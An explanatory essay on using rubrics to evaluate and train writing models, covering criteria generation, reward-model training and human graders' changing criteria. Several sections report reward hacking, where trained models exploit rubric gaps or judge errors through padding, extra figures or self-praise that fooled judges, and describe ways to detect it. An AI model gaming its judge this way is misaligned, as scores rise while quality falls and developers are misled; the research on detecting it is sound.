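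GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote sections and judged them. When asked only to choose the better section, they picked the model's version over the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. They saw each pair in both orders, so favouring the first text can't explain the result. When they scored the sections with criteria generated for each paper, the model's version scored higher in every comparison.

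The prompt for generating those criteria explains much of this. It instructed the generator to name the claims, methods and results that the section had to convey, and to avoid criteria that could apply to any paper. A model given the whole paper can fit most of those items into one section, whereas the paper's authors had deliberately left many of them for other sections. The criteria therefore rewarded sections that condensed the whole paper.

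### Revising the prompt until the expert text wins

Li and colleagues revised the prompt instead of correcting individual criteria, so that the improvements would carry over to new papers. They used 13 papers with four sections each, eight papers for revising the prompt and five for checking it. Each round had four steps:

1. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, read each paper without the missing section and used the current prompt to generate weighted criteria.
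2. The same model scored the original section and a section it had written itself, from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program averaged the scores and deducted points for a section much longer or shorter than the original.
3. The program subtracted the model's score from the expert's to get the gap for each section, then averaged the gaps.
4. A second model, Kimi K2.6, read the prompt, the average scores and a summary of each case, starting with those where the expert did worst. It then rewrote the prompt to widen the gap. Its instructions were to do this for reasons of quality, not superficial signs of who had written the text.

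On the five papers kept for checking, the experts initially averaged 3.4 and the model 7.6, a gap of −4.2. The gap became positive in the fourth round and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth. Most of the change came from lower scores for the model, whose average fell to 2.7 while the experts' rose only to 5.0. Those two averages are 2.3 apart, so they probably come from a different round than the peak. The peak is the best of several rounds on just 20 sections, so it may be a little high.

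The best prompt suggests four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0.35–0.40 | Nothing that belongs in another section |
| Selection | 0.25–0.30 | Only the points this section needs, joined into an argument |
| Concision | 0.15–0.20 | Every sentence helps the section do its job |
| Precision | 0.10–0.15 | The few specific details that the section does need |

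It also has rules for each type of section. For example, a related-work section must not mention the authors' own method, and one small lapse caps the scope score at 5.

The criteria probably became so few and so similar from paper to paper for several reasons. The prompt had a length limit, so Kimi K2.6 had to merge its advice instead of adding to it. It also received only summaries of the cases, so it could correct only recurring faults. The most common fault was including too much, and a criterion about what to leave out can be much the same for every paper.

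The result is close to a static rubric for each type of section, although a model still adapts it to the paper. The first criteria failed largely because the model was prompted for coverage, not simply because a model wrote them.

Even a good rubric needs a capable model to apply it. Using criteria from another run, GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark both scored the experts' writing above the models'. But the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, using revised criteria for stories, still scored model-written passages above those by prize-winning novelists.

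### Quality or authorship

This method assumes that the human text is better, which is often false for ordinary writers. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, three students of Korean language and literature scored six student essays and 24 LLM essays with a 100-point rubric. The LLM essays averaged 18.35 points more. Nearly 45% of that gap came from spelling conventions and suitable register, on which the LLM essays got full marks almost every time. Revising that rubric until the student essays scored higher could easily have made it worse.

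Li and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using only good papers, but they used a model to choose them. Muse Spark rated 400 papers for writing quality, and the researchers kept the top 13. The same model then generated the criteria and judged the sections. For stories, the researchers used novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, and for encyclopedia articles, ones that Wikipedia's editors had reviewed. Prizes and editors' reviews are better signs of quality because they don't depend on a model's ratings.

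Even with excellent human texts, a rubric can widen the gap by rewarding any habit experts have and models lack, whether or not readers care about it. The revised prompt includes an explicit instruction to produce criteria that separate excellent human writing from competent model writing. It also bars methods and most exact results from abstracts, though many readers look for both there. That rule may reflect how the eight papers behind the revisions were written more than any general standard of good writing.

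The criteria seem to measure more than whether a person or a model wrote a section. The human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points when they came from high-quality papers, by 0.95 for medium-quality papers and by 0.37 for low-quality ones. People wrote all of these papers, so authorship alone can't explain why the gap varied. However, Muse Spark probably rated these papers too, so the pattern may be partly due to model judges agreeing with one another about good writing.

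In a better test, readers would choose between the original and the model's section without knowing which was which. A rubric that measures quality should predict their choices, even when they prefer the model's version.

### Training a writer on the score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several texts for each request and a judge scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to write like the texts that scored above average. Over many rounds, this pushes the model towards whatever earns points most easily, including things its designers never meant to reward.

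Training can expose gaps in a rubric that grading existing texts does not. Suppose a rubric for school letters gives a point for each relevant figure. If no letter in the test set has more than six figures, the criterion may seem harmless. But a model trained against the rubric could learn to write letters with 30 figures, because they score higher.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric as causes of this problem. They trained a small model on medical and science questions. To find the judge's errors, they had three stronger models recheck the criteria the trained model had just begun to pass.

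With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the newly passed medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the more capable GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error, about a third of the total, was passing a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. This is another reason to give each requirement its own item.

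A better judge did not fix the gaps in the rubric. After training on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. It's easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong, and about 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded including something, while less than 9% covered correctness or things to avoid.

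But no people compared these answers, so the evidence that quality fell comes from model judges working without a rubric. In Li and colleagues' test, such judges preferred model-written sections to the experts' originals. They might be more reliable on medical answers than on academic prose, but neither study tests this.

Writing may be harder to exploit in this way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a smaller decline in science and dialogue than in medical answers, and writing improved, though the researchers don't know why. Just naming a checklist item earned about a third as much credit as adding real content in medicine, but no measurable credit in writing.

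Developers can look for exploitation during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), two judges grade the same texts every 20 steps: the one used in training and a stronger one from another model family. If the training judge's scores increasingly exceed the stronger judge's, the model is probably exploiting the training judge's errors. Because both judges use the same criteria, this comparison can miss gaps in the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* also leaves out some criteria at random at each step so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts.

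### Training on expert-aligned criteria

Li and colleagues used their revised criteria to train Qwen3.5-27B to write sections of papers, a method they call RL-XAR (reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics). After one round of training, they revised the prompt again to find what still separated the model from the experts, then trained on both sets of criteria. They kept a third set for testing only. The table scales the scores so that the human sections get 10.

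| Writer | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, for comparison | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

After one round of training, the model outscored the experts on the criteria it had trained on but did much worse than before on the second set. Part of that drop was unsurprising because the second set was meant to find this model's faults. The second round of training returned its score on that set to the starting level.

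On the second set of criteria, seven of the nine other models tested, including the untrained Qwen3.5-27B, scored higher than the human sections. Criteria that expose one model's faults may be useless for judging another, so evaluators should test them on several writers.

The researchers then compared sections that the trained and untrained models had written for the researchers' own papers. They didn't know which model had written which, and they preferred the trained model's version 16 times to 2. That result is unlikely to be chance, and authors are well placed to notice when a section emphasises the wrong things. But they had also designed the training and knew which fault it was meant to remove. Both versions came from models, so the result doesn't show whether readers prefer the experts' sections. The researchers also preferred the trained model's story continuations, by 19 to 1.

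The rubric also missed that the stories' sentences had become too long. Training raised the story score from 2.8 to 8.2, the highest of any model tested, but it also raised the average sentence length from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human passages. When the researchers added a simple program that rewarded similarity to the human text on features such as sentence length and punctuation, the average fell to 20 words, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

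For Wikipedia sections, the trained model improved only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues suspect that the judge they used in training was too weak for this task. They report no human comparison for these sections.

### Fixing criteria before training or revising them during it

RL-XAR revises its criteria between rounds of training. OnlineRubrics, the method introduced in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), adds new ones at every step. A model compares eight pairs of answers to the same request, each with one answer from the current writer and one from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. If recent letters had begun to include "This letter is clear and compassionate", the model could add a criterion against self-praise, which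 has fooled judges in other training runs.

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains the writing model to generate the criteria as well. For each request, the model writes eight texts and four sets of new criteria, and a frozen copy of the original model rejects invalid criteria. Training rewards sets that separate the current texts and rank them much as the other sets do. The system drops a criterion once every text meets it, because it no longer helps the model improve. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the sets doesn't prove that they are right.

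*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) keeps its criteria fixed. For each request, a model lists 15 to 20 possible dimensions, merges them into five to eight, and writes level descriptors for each. The writing model receives these criteria before it starts, both in training and afterwards, when a small generator supplies them for new requests.

| Method | Comparison | Result from model judges | Result from people |
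|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Fixed human-written criteria against the same criteria with additions | Win rate on general requests up from 46.4% to 55.0% | None |
| EvoRubric (8B) | Fixed generated criteria against evolving ones | WritingBench up from 65.1 to 67.6, creative writing from 41.8 to 45.9 | Medical answers only |
| Writer-R1 (8B) | Untrained model against trained model | WritingBench up from 0.713 to 0.871, HelloBench from 0.682 to 0.733 | Experts' rubric scores up from 0.592 to 0.741 |

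In the OnlineRubrics tests, a model judge compared answers without a rubric, and much of the gain may come from longer answers. After adjusting for length, the win rate was 28.2% for the untrained model, 28.0% after training on fixed human-written criteria and 30.4% when further criteria were added. The fixed criteria brought no gain beyond longer answers, at least on this benchmark. Training on human-written criteria still beat training on generated ones on seven of nine measures.

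The EvoRubric results suggest that revising criteria during training helps little unless the model that generates them is trained too. When a separate, untrained model revised the criteria, the smaller writing model's two writing scores were less than a point higher than with fixed criteria. Most of the gain came from also training the criteria generator. A model judge assigned these scores using the benchmarks' own rubrics. When readers compared 50 medical answers, they preferred EvoRubric to the version with the untrained generator 42% to 28%, with the rest ties. With so few answers, that lead could be due to chance.

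Writer-R1 has the largest gains, but its training on rubric scores accounts for only some of them. On WritingBench, the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version rose from 0.681 to 0.863. Training on good examples without criteria raised it to 0.725. Adding the three-stage criteria brought it to 0.816, and reinforcement learning on rubric scores added the last 0.047. When the model generated its criteria in one step instead of three, it scored only 0.719 before reinforcement learning, slightly worse than with no criteria.

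Seeing the criteria helps the writer considerably. DeepSeek-V3.2, with no extra training, scored 0.796 alone and 0.864 after revising its work with criteria from Writer-R1's generator. WritingBench's criteria also come from a model that has read the request, so a writer given a similar list can probably anticipate many of them.

Scores fell on some tasks. On HelloBench, the smaller version's score for summaries fell from 0.736 to 0.685. Padding is an unlikely cause, because the summaries were slightly shorter than before. The larger version's score for dialogue fell from 0.725 to 0.717, which may be noise.

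Four experts also scored the texts without knowing which model had written them, and found gains for both versions. They used the same criteria and scale as the model judges, so their scores are good evidence that the trained models met the criteria better. But to find out whether the writing itself had improved, Zhao and colleagues would have needed to ask the experts which texts they preferred.

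## How people's own criteria change, and how to involve them

Comparing a rubric with the criteria people write, or with the texts they prefer, assumes that people know what they want before they start reading. If their criteria change as they read, a list that suits the head teacher before grading may no longer suit them after twenty letters. Part of the gap between generated and human criteria would then be due to changes in people's own criteria.

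### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this change "criteria drift". They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests yes/no criteria for a model's outputs, writes several automatic checks for each criterion and keeps the checks that best match the user's grades. Nine people who use language models in commercial products tried it. The supplied task was for a model to pick out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets.

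While grading outputs as good or bad, five participants wanted to add criteria because they had come across new kinds of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to accept a list if most of the names were proper nouns. Another had to rethink the rule on hashtags after noticing that some outputs gave "#Nike" as "Nike".

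At the end, the nine participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well the checks matched their grades. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria. In some cases the tool also contributed, because its code didn't check what the person had meant.

The study shows that criteria can change, but not that the later ones are better. Someone who accepts "most" instead of "all" may have learned what matters, or may have got used to mediocre outputs. The task was also very different from long-form writing. Readers can notice much more in a 900-word letter than in a list of names, so their criteria could drift more. But a head teacher who has read hundreds of school letters may start with firmer criteria.

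The closest later evidence on longer texts is from *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026). Twelve people with experience of model judges each spent 25 minutes correcting a model's scores on one of four tasks, including essay scoring. They discovered their criteria gradually, by looking at scored texts, and one person working on essays wondered whether the list would ever be complete. But the researchers combined the findings from all four tasks and didn't count how often anyone's criteria changed.

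Research on university marking suggests that many experienced readers don't start from a list of criteria. In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked 12 lecturers to think aloud as they graded two written assignments. The lecturers judged each assignment as a whole. Many didn't use the written criteria, and those who did mostly used them afterwards to check or justify a grade. Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that breaking a judgment into preset criteria loses some of its complexity and can distort grades.

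Drift isn't always large, though. The teachers in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) revised their rubrics for a bioinformatics course after marking a sample of students' answers by hand. They rarely needed major changes and mostly clarified the wording. Answers in a science course usually have more definite content than a letter to parents, so graders have less to discover while reading them.

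### Conditions that experts stated in advance

The strongest evidence for writing criteria before reading comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarks AI-written science papers. Ten scientists took part, most of them from US national laboratories. For each of 15 published or forthcoming papers, a scientist proposed a follow-up study and stated what it would have to achieve.

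A model turned these conditions into task instructions and rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits. One edit broadened a criterion that had accepted only a narrow specialist literature as justification for a method. Another replaced the name of a software setting with the physical requirement behind it, that an isolated atom has zero energy.

The scientists then read three AI-written papers on each follow-up, without knowing which AI agent had written each one. Lee and colleagues split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms and checked whether any rubric item covered each criticism. If one did, they also checked whether the model judge's verdict matched the scientist's.

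| What the scientists assessed | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met the research goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 89% | 69% |

These percentages are averages across the 15 follow-ups. With every criticism weighted equally, the rubric covered a major weakness and the judge agreed about it in 104 of 133 cases (78%). For quality and impact, this happened in 35 of 73 cases (48%).

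One scientist complained that a paper didn't tell a story or guide the reader through its findings, and no rubric item covered this. Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. Two items covered this point, but the judge accepted the paper's comparison of its method with several earlier ones as enough. Lee and colleagues leave judgments of this kind to expert reviewers.

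The 97% figure is probably a little high. The same scientists set the conditions and wrote the criticisms, so another reviewer might have raised different points. None of the 135 papers in the benchmark met every condition, so reviewers had plenty of basic failures to write about. Criticism of better papers would focus more on quality and impact, which the rubrics covered less.

### What people can say before they read

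The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Coverage measures only whether a subject is on the list. In EvalGen, people often kept the subject but changed what they would accept, as with the proper nouns. Similarly, a scientist can ask in advance for a method grounded in earlier work, but decide whether a list of comparisons is enough only when reading the paper. Eight of the nine EvalGen participants were also pleased that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, so even in that study people could recognise many of their requirements early.

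Necessary conditions are the easiest criteria to state in advance. The head teacher knows before reading any draft that the letter must announce the closure and give the right date. Defining what makes a letter sound cold is much harder without a draft to read.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much of people's shared taste explicit criteria can capture. For short stories on Reddit, they trained one model to predict upvotes from a story's scores on a list of criteria. Another model could also learn from the text itself. They measured the chance that each would rank a more popular story above a less popular one, with 0.5 meaning a guess. The first reached 0.665 and the second 0.792, so the criteria captured this share of the predictable preference:

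(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

Expanding the list from 8 to 144 criteria raised the first model's result from 0.607 to 0.665, but didn't close the gap. Spangher and colleagues estimate that finding every remaining criterion would raise the result only to about 0.668. The second model may have picked up some patterns unrelated to quality, although the researchers tried to remove them.

Two people looked at texts, drawn from several fields, whose appeal the criteria had missed. They could often name a reason for the appeal, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but found it harder to describe those qualities further. For stories on expert-chosen "best of" lists, the criteria did as well as the full model, so what they miss may have more to do with what a crowd enjoys than with what editors select.

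### When competent readers disagree

Even if every reader had settled criteria, those criteria might differ. The experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues often disagreed, and so do people who compare stories. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three annotators compared stories by two versions of a model, and each pair of annotators agreed on the better story in 76.8% to 84.8% of cases.

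Marks can vary even more. Times Higher Education's *Examiners give hugely different marks* describes a study in which six assessors marked each of 20 university assignments. For nine of the assignments, one assessor ranked the work best and another ranked it worst. Only one assignment got the same rank from all six of its assessors. The readers in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* agreed only weakly on creativity and natural phrasing, the qualities on which the student essays did best.

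The choice of readers can also change which text wins. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 82.7% of experts preferred human writing to AI writing produced by prompting alone, compared with 44.0% of lay readers. After the AI was trained further on books, most people in both groups preferred its writing. A rubric fitted to the experts would therefore have been a poor guide to what lay readers liked in the first comparison.

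Giving a fault a familiar name also doesn't ensure that readers agree on which texts have it. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) cites a study in which people labelled texts as "AI slop" or not. Kappa between pairs of readers ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, so some pairs agreed less often than chance would predict.

If parents split 60 to 40 over which of two letters is better, no single rubric can match the preference of more than 60% of them. The evaluator has to decide whose preferences count. Parents may want to know what happens to their children's lessons, while school governors may want every budget figure. Instead of looking for rubric weights that suit both groups, the head teacher could grade the letter by the parents' criteria and send the governors a separate page of figures.

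Some disagreement between readers arises only because individual readers are inconsistent. To find out how much, the evaluator can ask the same readers to regrade a few of the letters some weeks later. If readers disagree with their own earlier grades about as often as they disagree with one another, better instructions or more readers may help. If each reader is consistent, the readers probably want different things.

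### Revising a model's draft by hand

A model can draft the criteria, but a person should read some texts before approving them. This procedure leaves room for criteria to change while keeping scores comparable:

1. A model drafts the criteria from the request.
2. Before looking at the draft, a person grades 10 to 20 varied texts and writes down a reason for each grade.
3. The person compares those reasons with the draft, then deletes, rewords and adds criteria.
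4. The person chooses the must-haves.
5. The person saves the rubric with a version number, a date and the reasons for the changes.
6. After any later change, the judge rescores every earlier text that is still in the comparison.

Reading examples first takes time, but both EvalGen participants who began by grading found it useful, and another who began differently said that everyone should look at 20 examples first. The sample needs texts that take different approaches, because ten similar letters will mostly show the same faults. *RubricCraft* (2026) automates a version of this process by drawing criteria from the differences between several attempts at a task. The sample shouldn't include the texts that the rubric will later compare, or the person may adjust the criteria until the text they prefer scores highest.

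Suppose the head teacher has the five generated criteria for the music letter but, before reading them, grades a dozen other letters, some from other schools and some written by models. Two explain how families should return borrowed equipment. Several include every available figure and are tiring to read. The head teacher then revises the draft criteria.

| Draft criterion | Change | Version 2 |
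|---|---|---|
| Uses all the supplied figures | Reworded | Gives the figures that parents need to understand the decision |
| Covers the background | Deleted | None, because it rewards much of the same information |
| Is close to 900 words | Kept | A program counts the words |
| States the decision at the start | Made a must-have | The first paragraph says that the programme will close |
| Acknowledges the loss | Kept | Sample letters show a high and a low score |
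| None | Added | Says what will happen to loaned instruments |

The deletion follows a rule in *iRULER* (2026), which includes a rubric for grading rubrics. A rubric earns the top level for its choice of criteria only if it defines them so precisely that each piece of evidence counts under just one criterion.

Text A now fails the must-have because it announces the closure late, and text B passes. If neither letter mentions the loaned instruments, B wins but still needs a paragraph about them. Making the instruments a must-have too would give both letters zero, and the rubric would no longer show which draft was better. The head teacher can keep the instruments as an ordinary criterion while comparing drafts, then require that they be mentioned before the letter is sent.

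Another check is to ask a model for a letter that meets every criterion in version 2 but that parents would still dislike. The letter might open with the closure and then blame parents for not raising enough money. The head teacher would probably reject it at once, despite not having thought to write a criterion against blaming parents. *Rubricon* does something similar automatically. It generates responses meant to satisfy the current rubric, looks for their faults and turns those into new criteria.

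If the head teacher adds that criterion after the judge has scored six drafts, the judge needs to rescore all six under version 3. The head teacher should also review the earlier hand grades. One EvalGen participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with previous grades, which made the grades a worse guide to what the participant wanted. If a change makes a criterion easier to meet, a colleague can read a few of the letters that now pass and say whether they are good enough to send.

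People with less time can contribute in other ways. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a model uses a draft rubric to predict the comments an expert made on a text, then revises the rubric where its predictions were wrong. A school could try this with comments the head teacher has already written on old drafts. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a simpler arrangement, in which experts refine a model's draft once, and reports that sharing the resulting rubrics made people agree more with each other.

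One round of revision may be enough. The teachers on the bioinformatics course found that it usually fixed most systematic errors, and that further rounds risked fitting the rubric too closely to the sample and to one judge. The head teacher can check by grading five new letters. If none prompts a new criterion or a change to an old one, version 3 is ready to use. A new writing model may bring new faults, so another small sample is worth reading whenever the model changes.
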